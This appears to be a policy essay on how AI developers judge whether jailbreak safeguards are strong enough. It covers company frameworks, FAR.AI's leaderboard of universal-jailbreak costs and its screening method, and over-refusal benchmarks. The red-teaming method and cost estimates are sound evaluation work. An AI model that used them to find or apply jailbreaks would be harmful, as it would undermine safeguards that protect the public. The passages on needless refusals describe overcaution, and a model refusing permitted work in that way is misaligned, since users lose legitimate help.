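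OpenAI applied its own rules to its model Astra in the summer of 2026. Under those rules, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. After experts also watched it break through the defences of a hardened browser and operating system, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. On September 1, after several weeks of work on the safeguards, the company announced that they "sufficiently minimize the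 risk of severe harm".

Outsiders can see how the test results led OpenAI to decide that Astra was dangerous, but it is harder to follow how OpenAI decided that the model was safe enough. OpenAI published Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate on cyber jailbreak tests, but did not say whether a lower rate, such as 85 percent, would have been enough.

Capability thresholds involve judgement too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of the forum's member companies. Several depend on whether a model gives attackers "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the forum concedes that developers must decide what those words mean.

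### Who makes the decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the report's risk assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

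At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework*, and the company's leaders decide. A board committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to a February 2025 update (OpenAI, 2025). It is less clear who now prepares the evidence. Constantin (2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

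According to Google (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a rule that a model with dangerous capabilities can go on general release only after a corporate governance body approves its safety case. Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1 in April, adding a governance section. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

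Meta's 2025 framework gives the decision to a leadership team without naming its members. At xAI, now called SpaceXAI, "risk owners" are responsible for reducing particular risks. The framework xAI (2026) adopted on June 30 says the company will release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but its rules for accepting risk don't name who decides this.

At all five companies, insiders normally make the final decision. Anthropic's trust comes closest to an outside check, but the company needs its approval only when a decision involves comparisons with competitors.

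### What the safeguards have to achieve

A robustness criterion can set a number that test results must meet, describe an attacker the model must withstand, or leave the standard to someone's judgement.

| Company | Criterion | Type |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, until June 2026 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Number |
| Anthropic, its own plan for chemical and biological weapons | Classifiers are at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers | Comparison with a system that has published test results |
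| Anthropic, its advice to the industry | There is a strong case that attackers can't reliably get past the safeguards for long | Defeated attacker |
| OpenAI, for Astra | Safeguards "robustly prevent" attacks on well-protected systems | Defeated attacker |
| OpenAI, general rule | Risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Judgement |
| Google DeepMind | Severe risks are "minimised to an acceptable level" | Judgement |
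| Meta, 2025 | Development stops if a critical risk "cannot be mitigated" | Judgement |
| xAI, since June 2026 | Risks remain "within acceptable levels" | Judgement |

Describing the attacker makes a criterion easier to test, but only if the description includes a budget. OpenAI's criterion for Astra specifies what attackers must fail to do, but not how long they may try. Anthropic's most detailed description of an attacker is for models that could help a team design new biological or chemical weapons. The attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. A tester could check this by hiring such a team.

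However, Anthropic recommends that standard for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. For the same threat, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses. For less advanced chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations continuously but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

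Anthropic's comparison with its first Constitutional Classifiers looks firmer, because results for those classifiers have been published. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 4.4 percent of jailbreaks succeeded against them. Those results date from early 2025, and attackers have improved since, as AISI's automated attack on a deployed version showed. A new classifier could therefore match the earlier results and still be easy to break. The policy doesn't say which attacks Anthropic should use for the comparison.

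Meta's criterion depends partly on what attackers can do without the model. Under the company's 2025 framework, as METR quotes it, the criterion is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A capability that several rival models share may therefore not meet it, however dangerous the capability is.

### The number xAI dropped

The framework xAI (2025) published that December had the clearest pass mark of the five. The company had worked with SecureBio on a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

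The June 2026 framework no longer includes a maximum answer rate among its rules for accepting risk. It refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without giving their values, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

The old number was weaker than it looked. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the rule as it applied to Grok 4, points out that xAI didn't say whether the answer rate included jailbreaks. If the rate excluded jailbreaks, a model could pass by refusing every plain request, even if every jailbreak worked.

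Even if the rule covered jailbreaks, it would also need an attack budget, and it doesn't specify how many attempts a test should allow. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting an answer to a restricted question within 14 attempts. The rule also counts every restricted question equally, though the few that the model answers might be the most dangerous. A more useful version would require, for example, that five specialists with 40 hours each obtain no more than one of the 20 most dangerous answers.

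Grok 4.20 did well by such a measure. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April while the rule was still in force, reports that the model gave prohibited answers to almost none of a set of harmful chat requests, and to only 1 or 2 percent when users added jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with software tools, the violation rate was 30 percent. The rule didn't cover those tasks because it applied only to questions about biology and chemistry. FAR.AI later jailbroke the newer Grok 4.5 for under $300. The two results concern different models, so they don't contradict each other, but a low success rate for one set of jailbreaks is weak evidence of what a determined attacker would have to spend.

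A numerical limit can also be lenient. The same December framework allowed a model to lie in just under half of the cases in an honesty test. Still, a stated limit lets outsiders see when a company has exceeded or relaxed it, and xAI's new wording makes both much harder to detect.

xAI did strengthen another part of its framework. In December it relied on the model's basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks, on the grounds that its models were still less capable than a human professional. By June it acknowledged that leading models could give attackers meaningful help, and it had added filters and monitoring to its defences against them.

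### Fable 5's launch criterion

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains no pass mark for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, because none of the policy's four capability thresholds concerns people who use a model for cyberattacks. The company instead said in public statements about the model that it aimed for any jailbreak to either be narrow or require extensive resources to produce, with monitoring to catch what gets past the classifiers.

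The reasoning is that an attacker needs a jailbreak that is broad and takes little effort. A narrow jailbreak leaves later steps of the attack blocked, and one that takes a lot of effort gives the provider time to notice the attempts. Anthropic hopes that it and its partners will find serious jailbreaks before attackers do. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. When it announced the model's return on June 30, it was also setting up a team to watch its main channels for reported jailbreaks around the clock.

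AISI's pre-launch test shows how hard the criterion is to apply. Within hours, its experts found a jailbreak that worked for single questions in several areas of cybersecurity, so it was neither obviously narrow nor obviously very expensive. But it was unreliable on long tasks, so Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it was too limited to prevent a release. Someone who thinks single answers can substantially help a skilled attacker could just as reasonably conclude that the safeguards had failed. The criterion sets no minimum cost or maximum breadth that would settle the disagreement.

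The same problem arose after the launch, when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor, but the US government had already responded with the export controls that led to the model's withdrawal.

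Anthropic also decides which results count as jailbreaks. When a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity, such as a sophisticated cyberattack. Persuading the model to continue after it had refused didn't qualify, because the classifiers were still working. This definition sensibly focuses on harm, but the company whose product is being tested judges whether a claimed failure meets it.

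### The safety margin and who pays for it

Much of Anthropic's confidence in Fable 5 comes from the wide safety margin in its classifiers. Anthropic trains them to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless. The margin is mostly requests for low-risk work that could serve either attack or defence, and Anthropic can widen or narrow it later.

The margin also limits the damage from a small jailbreak. Suppose a library wants its chatbot to keep the ending of a 20-chapter mystery secret, so a classifier blocks every question about the last three chapters. A reader who gets past the classifier to ask about chapter 18 still doesn't learn who the murderer is. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 was of this kind. The disadvantage of the margin is that a book club can't use the chatbot to discuss chapter 18.

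On average, the safeguards fired in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but this figure doesn't show how the interruptions are spread across customers. For example, 4 percent of customers could be interrupted in every session and the rest never. People who work on security or debug code probably make up much of the affected group. They usually still get an answer, but from the less capable Opus 4.8.

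Anthropic exempted some defenders by giving them Mythos 5. When access resumed in late June, it went first to American organisations that the government had approved. A large company in that group could do defensive work without Fable 5's wider restrictions, but an independent researcher or a small foreign firm doing the same work was still subject to them. The margin therefore most hinders defenders whom Anthropic and the government have not vetted, many of whom have the fewest alternatives.

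OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra and expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. The safeguards can interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity, especially when an agent runs for a long time. If the monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding product Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops instead, so businesses with their own products built on Astra may lose more work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities.

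Developers also lose out, since frustrated customers can leave. This gives them a good reason to make classifiers more accurate, but also to narrow the safety margin before the classifiers have improved.

### An outside assessment of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, working for the research organisation SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria. They published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

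Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group, was 54 percent overall, so a company at the median could triple its score by copying its competitors.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
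| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The researchers' standard for safeguards is close to a pass mark. A company should first state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then pair each level of dangerous capability with a measurable level of protection, explain why that protection keeps the risk below the limit, and pause if it can't reach the required level. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining the risk it would accept, and without that limit it's hard to show that any level of protection is enough.

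These scores measure written commitments, so they can underrate a company with careful engineers and a vague document, or overrate one that ignores an excellent document. The researchers acknowledge this, and that their scoring involves subjective judgement. Standards from industries with decades of accident records may be too high for AI companies. The peer ceiling avoids this problem because it includes only practices that at least one company had already adopted.

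Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave companies free to decide later what they have promised. OpenAI's criterion has the same weakness because its Safety Advisory Group decides what "sufficiently minimized" means. The group could recommend releasing one model with a 90 percent refusal rate and another with a 60 percent rate without breaking the rule.

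### Whether the 2026 revisions answer the criticism

OpenAI has added documents without replacing that criterion. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on accepting risk, allocating responsibility and changing the rules. It wrote the document to explain how its practices fit new laws, and says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the Preparedness Framework, but two weeks later it approved Astra under the old wording.

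On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework for putting them into practice. A safety case would at least show the advisory group's reasoning, but someone would still have to decide whether that reasoning was good enough.

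OpenAI has a measurement that it could turn into a pass mark. In one set of tests for Astra, adaptive attackers get a budget of n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it resists every attempt. OpenAI plots the model's success rate as n grows. Before testing the next model, it could announce that the model must resist, say, 95 percent of such attackers at a budget of 100 attempts. For Astra, it published the curve without stating a minimum success rate.

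Anthropic's revisions made the company more open but loosened its main commitment. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version adopted in February 2026 made this promise conditional. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It now promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have shown that they can contain catastrophic risks. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

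In return, the company has to publish its reasoning in the Risk Reports, including why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. An April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic agreed to disclose where it had removed material from the public version of a report. But it also stopped promising the complete version to all staff with regular clearance, and now has to give it to at least 200 employees.

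Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which addresses one of Stelling and colleagues' complaints, that outsiders often can't tell a justified revision from a weakened promise. It has also set a goal that outsiders could check, which is for its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined. Meeting that goal would improve the evidence, but the goal doesn't define what results would be good enough.

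xAI moved in the opposite direction by removing its number. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first, moved Meta up from sixth to fourth, and moved xAI down from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. The index covers much more than frameworks, so xAI's fall can't be put down to the missing answer rate.

The law may encourage developers to set vague limits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised a rate below 1 in 20 and released a model with a rate of 1 in 10 would have broken its promise, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had misjudged an "acceptable" risk. Nothing suggests that xAI removed its number for this reason.

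### How much discretion developers should have

Developers have some good arguments for relying on judgement. They know their systems far better than outsiders do and can see which layer stopped an attack, what their monitors miss, and how quickly they can fix a flaw. Attacks also change faster than policies. A framework written in 2024 around a fixed list of jailbreaks would have been useless by 2026, and a company told to reach a particular score could train its model on that test without making it much safer. Anthropic says it stopped specifying detailed controls for future models because the lists proved too rigid.

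Developers also have no accepted unit for a pass mark. The same models can rank differently when measured by hours, dollars or success rates, and the Frontier Model Forum says companies haven't agreed on how much help to an attacker counts as significant. Choosing a number too early might give people misplaced confidence.

Judgement can also make a company more cautious. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development because it could not rule out critical capabilities, even though it had not yet established that the model had them. The company also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. These decisions were expensive, but OpenAI made them shortly after its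 agents had broken into Hugging Face, when it was under unusual public pressure to be careful.

The main objection is that the people who judge the safeguards work for a company that earns money from the release, while outsiders suffer most of the harm if the judgement is wrong. Suppose narrowing a safety margin would bring in $10 million from customers and cause an expected $30 million of damage to other people. If the developer expects to pay only $2 million of that in lawsuits and lost business, it gains $8 million by narrowing the margin, while society as a whole loses $20 million. Honest executives may still choose the wider margin, but they would be acting against the company's financial interest, and a competitor might not do the same.

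Expertise doesn't answer this objection. It makes a developer the best judge of how to attack its own model and whether a repair works, but not of how much risk strangers should bear. Similarly, understanding a dam doesn't entitle an engineer to decide how often the town below it may flood. A company could remain free to choose tests and safeguards while somebody else set the level of risk.

Letting developers change their own rules is harder to defend than letting them use judgment in applying those rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it could lower a standard on the day it launches a model without breaking its own rules. Developers could remove this temptation without agreeing on a common metric.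 Each would publish its criterion and attack budget before testing a model, and apply them to that model's release even if it revised its framework in the meantime.

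## A minimum standard set by outside testers

An outside organisation can hold several developers to the same standard without waiting for them to adopt it. FAR.AI tried this in July 2026 with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published with the results in the *AI Security Leaderboard*.

FAR.AI concedes that the right level of robustness is hard to define, because attackers differ, they look for the weakest point, and a full safety case needs detailed modelling of the risk. It argues that a minimum is much easier to set. If an attack is readily available and other developers already run defences that stop it, a company has little excuse for releasing a model that the attack defeats. The standard requires a model to withstand a defined set of common jailbreaks aimed at mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks.

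A test of this kind can show that a model is weak but not that it is safe, because a model that resists a simple attack may still fail against a stronger one.

The minimum also depends on what the rest of the industry has achieved. In 2024, when an AISI expert could break a leading system in ten minutes with a publicly known weakness, a standard based on competitors' defences would have required very little. Two companies have since worked for more than a year to improve their layered defences, so FAR.AI can now ask for much more while asking only for defences already in use. But a standard based on existing defences cannot require one that no developer has deployed, however dangerous the models become.

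### How FAR.AI tested the models

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested a sample. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

They tried these on 360 harmful requests, split equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half the requests state a harmful aim openly. The other half ask for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed them. With one exception, the four main models classified every request as harmful or blocked it, so the results reflect how well the safeguards held rather than disagreements about what counts as harm.

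Running every combination on every request would have taken more than two million attempts, so FAR.AI screened the combinations in three rounds, separately for each model and domain.

| Round | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | At least half |
| 2 | 24 | At least half |
| 3 | 72 | At least 75% |

A combination that passes the third round counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The short first round loses few good candidates. If attempts are independent, a combination that works on 75 percent of requests will pass the first round 97 percent of the time, while one that works on 25 percent will pass only about 11 percent.

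### Two weak models and two strong ones

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

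These counts understate the value of expertise because the expert's list was half as long. About 6 percent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2 percent and 46 percent. The expert hadn't tailored the list to either model.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four. The companies' systems blocked most biology requests to Grok 4.5 and nearly all of those to Gemini 3.1 Pro before the model could answer, even when no jailbreak was attached. Neither system blocked any explosives requests at that stage. This supports FAR.AI's view that the weaknesses are fixable, since both companies already had a defence they could have extended. Other defences can also work. OpenAI's system let most chemical and explosives requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, which still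 resisted every jailbreak.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates one result. It describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, but the figure counts any jailbreak that worked in at least one domain, and none of the random jailbreaks worked in biology.

FAR.AI also tested some older models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The expert's list produced ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5. A company can evidently make a model more robust in one domain while neglecting the others.

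Before publishing, FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted copy so that they could correct errors and fix the flaws. For later models, the best comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan. It reports that in November 2026 a single jailbreak attempt on Google's Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 5.7 percent of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2 percent for biological ones, compared with 1.4 and 2.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's model was still easier to break, but Gray Swan counts single successes, not universal jailbreaks, so these rates don't establish whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI found.

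### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 figure is FAR.AI's total spending on random attacks against Grok 4.5, about $3,700, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to check that it is reliable. FAR.AI therefore makes a second estimate, which is roughly

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × duplication factor

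Suppose a reader pays ten cents per attempt to attack the library chatbot and has a list of 1,000 wordings, 20 of which are universal jailbreaks. If the reader tries them in random order, it will take about 50 wordings to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI calculates that an attacker needs 103 attempts to be reasonably sure that a wording clears the 75 percent threshold. Making 103 attempts with each of the 50 wordings would cost $515.

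A sensible attacker would abandon poor wordings early. If the reader tries each wording on eight requests and continues only with those that succeed on at least half, perhaps 5 percent will pass. The average then falls to 8 + 0.05 × 95, or 12.75 attempts per wording, and the total cost falls to about $64.

FAR.AI then raises the estimate if the successful candidates are near-duplicates. If the 20 wordings share enough parts to make the factor two, the cost becomes about $128. This adjustment is debatable, because someone drawing at random from the list would find one of 20 near-copies just as quickly as one of 20 unrelated jailbreaks. The factor is more useful as a sign of how many separate weaknesses the developer has to repair.

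By this method, finding a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Biology is again the exception. An attacker who skipped the early screening would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. When FAR.AI varied its other assumptions, the dollar amounts changed but the order of the models didn't. The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by average spending, at $24, but the most expensive of its four broken domains by the second method.

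When no candidate wording works, the method can give only a lower bound on the cost of finding one that does. If all 1,000 of the reader's wordings fail, the share of such wordings that work is probably below 0.3 percent, so the reader should expect to try at least 333 similar ones to find one. At eight attempts each, that would cost $267. If 10,000 wordings had failed, the bound for the same chatbot would be $2,670. The bound therefore depends on how many wordings the testers tried as well as on how strong the safeguards are.

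FAR.AI's bound is $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, so it can't show which is stronger. The bound is the same for the two weaker models in biology. It also doesn't change when the attacker skips the early screening, even though that screening made a large difference elsewhere. The figure is therefore best read as a rough order of magnitude.

### The cut-offs at $500 and $5,000

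FAR.AI rates safeguards as weak if the estimated cost of breaking them is below $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000, and strong above that. It doesn't tie these cut-offs to any particular attacker, and a small change can move a model across them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber safeguards are rated moderate at $581, but a 15 percent price cut by Google would lower the rating to weak. Against an attacker who skips the early screening, the cost is $6,200, which would rate as strong.

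One way to justify a cut-off would be to show what attackers can afford. The novice attacker in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000, so a $5,000 cut-off would not exclude that person. That budget is also more than twice FAR.AI's bound for the strongest models. GovAI has sketched composite "safeguard levels" that would indicate whether a deployment's defences are adequate against different kinds of attacker.

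Detection could also justify a minimum price. At ten cents per attempt, $500 buys 5,000 attempts. If a provider reliably bans an attacker after 300, $500 may be high enough, because the attacker will also need new accounts. If the provider never notices, $5,000 may be too low. FAR.AI's estimate doesn't include the cost of replacing accounts, so a developer would have to add it before using the bands to make decisions.

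### What a model can pass without resisting

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would cost too much. It acknowledges they can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The results are therefore least informative about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that passed. AISI's adaptive attack cost only about $330 to run against an earlier Anthropic system, though it took months to develop. FAR.AI also tested the models only in chat, so its cyber results don't show whether a jailbroken agent could carry out a long attack.

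The automated grader is another weak point. When FAR.AI's staff checked it against 600 hand-labelled answers, it missed 23.6 percent of the true jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2.3 percent of the harmless answers. If it missed successes at that rate for every combination, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent.

In biology, the grader missed a third of the true jailbreaks, so a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67 percent on average and fail to count as universal. The misses can't be evenly spread across jailbreaks, because ten jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 did pass in biology. Still, the lack of biological jailbreaks for the newer models is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. FAR.AI replies that the grader's error rates were similar for Grok and Gemini, so comparisons between models should hold. That is reasonable for Grok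 and Gemini, but the hand-labelled answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained no true jailbreaks, so nobody knows how many the grader would miss on those models.

The threshold of 75 percent also excludes narrow jailbreaks, even though one harmful answer can be enough. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested the four models in spring 2026 and obtained a feasible attack plan from each in under 12 hours. The tests predate Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but a later model could meet FAR.AI's standard and still fail a test like GAO's if the method that produced the plan didn't work on most other requests.

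FAR.AI's cost figures are for an attacker who already has its toolkit. The organisation describes them as a relative comparison, not a price anyone would pay.

FAR.AI's work for developers gives it a reason to stay on good terms with companies it may later rank. It could also affect the results, because a developer that has already fixed flaws FAR.AI reported may do better on a test that the same people designed. Neither point makes the hundredfold gap implausible, but both are reasons for another group to repeat the study.

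### Measuring the fall under attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, measures how much worse a model behaves when someone attacks it. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define the "resilience gap" as

resilience gap = safe-answer rate without attacks − safe-answer rate under attack

One proposal is for a company to set a maximum acceptable drop in safety score under attack for each kind of harm before it releases a model. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that in the first draft of its benchmark, 35 of 39 text models received lower grades under attack, and the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points.

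A model can have a small gap between its safe-answer rates in normal use and under attack and still be unsafe. Suppose one model answers safely 99 percent of the time normally and 85 percent under attack, while another falls from 60 percent to 55. The second model's gap is 5 points instead of 14, but it gives harmful answers three times as often under attack. A limit on the gap makes sense only alongside a minimum safe-answer rate under attack.

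The draft can't yet serve as a common pass mark. MLCommons anonymized the published results, and the tests cover only English and single exchanges. MLCommons describes the grader's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". It had planned a full version for early 2026, but in June its website still listed the October 2025 draft. In February, MLCommons (2026) introduced a new method that begins by classifying attacks, arguing that results from ad hoc testing are hard to defend.

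Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that single-exchange benchmarks such as this one understate the danger from attackers who keep trying. It proposes a manual review of any model whose results differ by more than 15 percentage points between testing regimes. Using a number to trigger a review is easier to defend than using it to approve or reject a model, because a poorly chosen number then leads only to some extra work.

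### Counting needless refusals

A model that refused every question about chemistry would do very well on FAR.AI's chemical tests. Anthropic's system blocked all 360 harmful requests before Fable 5 could answer, but FAR.AI didn't test how many similar harmless requests it would have blocked.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, one prompt seeks a modern version of a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, and its partner asks for an account of the original. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, covers weapons, political violence and crime, but not cyberattacks. For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions that automated judges use to grade the answer. A model receives one score for the risk in its answers to the adversarial prompts and another for how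 often it refuses the harmless ones. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Model tested in 2025 | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.80 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Of these models, all now long out of date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least risky. OpenAI's o1 was somewhat riskier but refused about a quarter as many harmless prompts, and many users would have preferred it. Scale Labs ranks models by risk alone and puts the over-refusal score in brackets, so a model that refused every prompt could still rank first.

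Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that combines two kinds of error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, into one score. The index uses an adapted version of FORTRESS and four other tests. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. That weighting is a value judgement, but at least a company can't reach the top by refusing everything.

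SpaceXAI says it wants Grok 4.6, the successor to the weakest model FAR.AI ranked, to preserve legitimate uses such as scientific research and protecting critical infrastructure. If a minimum standard also limited needless refusals, the company could show whether it needed weaker safeguards to preserve those uses. GovAI likewise recommends that developers publish false-positive rates on harmless biology prompts.

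### Attackers can change models

An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so FAR.AI argues that the security of the leading models as a group depends heavily on the weakest ones. By its average-cost measure, an attacker who can choose among the four models pays $58 to break the cheapest one. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break, the attacker would still pay $58. If SpaceXAI raised Grok 4.5 to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost would rise to $278. If SpaceXAI and Google both caught up with the leaders, it would exceed $14,000.

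The weakest developer may have little reason to make that investment, because it would pay for the safeguards and risk losing customers, while much of the benefit would go to people who never use its products. A common minimum reduces this problem because every company has to bear similar costs.

The argument is strongest when the models are about equally capable. If only Fable 5 could help with a particular attack, breaking Grok 4.5 would not help the attacker, however low the price, and extra protection for Fable 5 would be very valuable. A single minimum for all models would then be too low for the most capable one and perhaps needlessly strict for the least capable.

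Models with downloadable weights are a bigger problem for a minimum standard. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write most of the harmful requests and to produce sample answers for its graders. It didn't check whether those answers were accurate. But if a freely available model can help an attacker as much as a hosted one can, raising the minimum for hosted models will achieve little. The standard is most valuable where hosted models can do something dangerous that downloadable ones can't.

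### When the floor becomes a target

Once buyers or governments rely on a test, developers have a reason to train for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. A developer could train its classifiers to recognise FAR.AI's 67 building blocks and pass the next test, but remain vulnerable to a building block that isn't among them.

Some training for the test is desirable, because the standard is meant to make developers block common attacks. Blocking 100 million known attack combinations does hinder attackers. Training for the test becomes a problem if the developer then stops looking for other combinations, or if a customer takes a pass as proof that the model is secure.

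Testers can make this harder by keeping some material secret. FAR.AI held back some attacks and plans to revise its standard as new ones appear. Scale AI keeps a private set of FORTRESS prompts. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and collects new attacks through public competitions, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes. MLCommons normally separates practice prompts from a hidden official set, but the prompts in its draft jailbreak benchmark came from the practice set, so developers could already have seen them.

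Secret tests are harder for outsiders to check, and a company that fails one may not know what to fix. A tester could publish most of the attacks, keep a comparable set hidden, and report a model's results on both. If a model resisted 99 percent of the published attacks but only 80 percent of the hidden ones, buyers would have good reason to suspect that its developer had trained it specifically to resist the published ones.

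## When governments decide: European rules and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Unlike FAR.AI, which can embarrass a company with a bad result, governments can take a model off the market. The EU's rules describe in advance how officials would do this, and let the developer propose the standard. The US government did it in June 2026, within about a day of hearing about a jailbreak, using export law and a standard it has not published.

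### What European law requires

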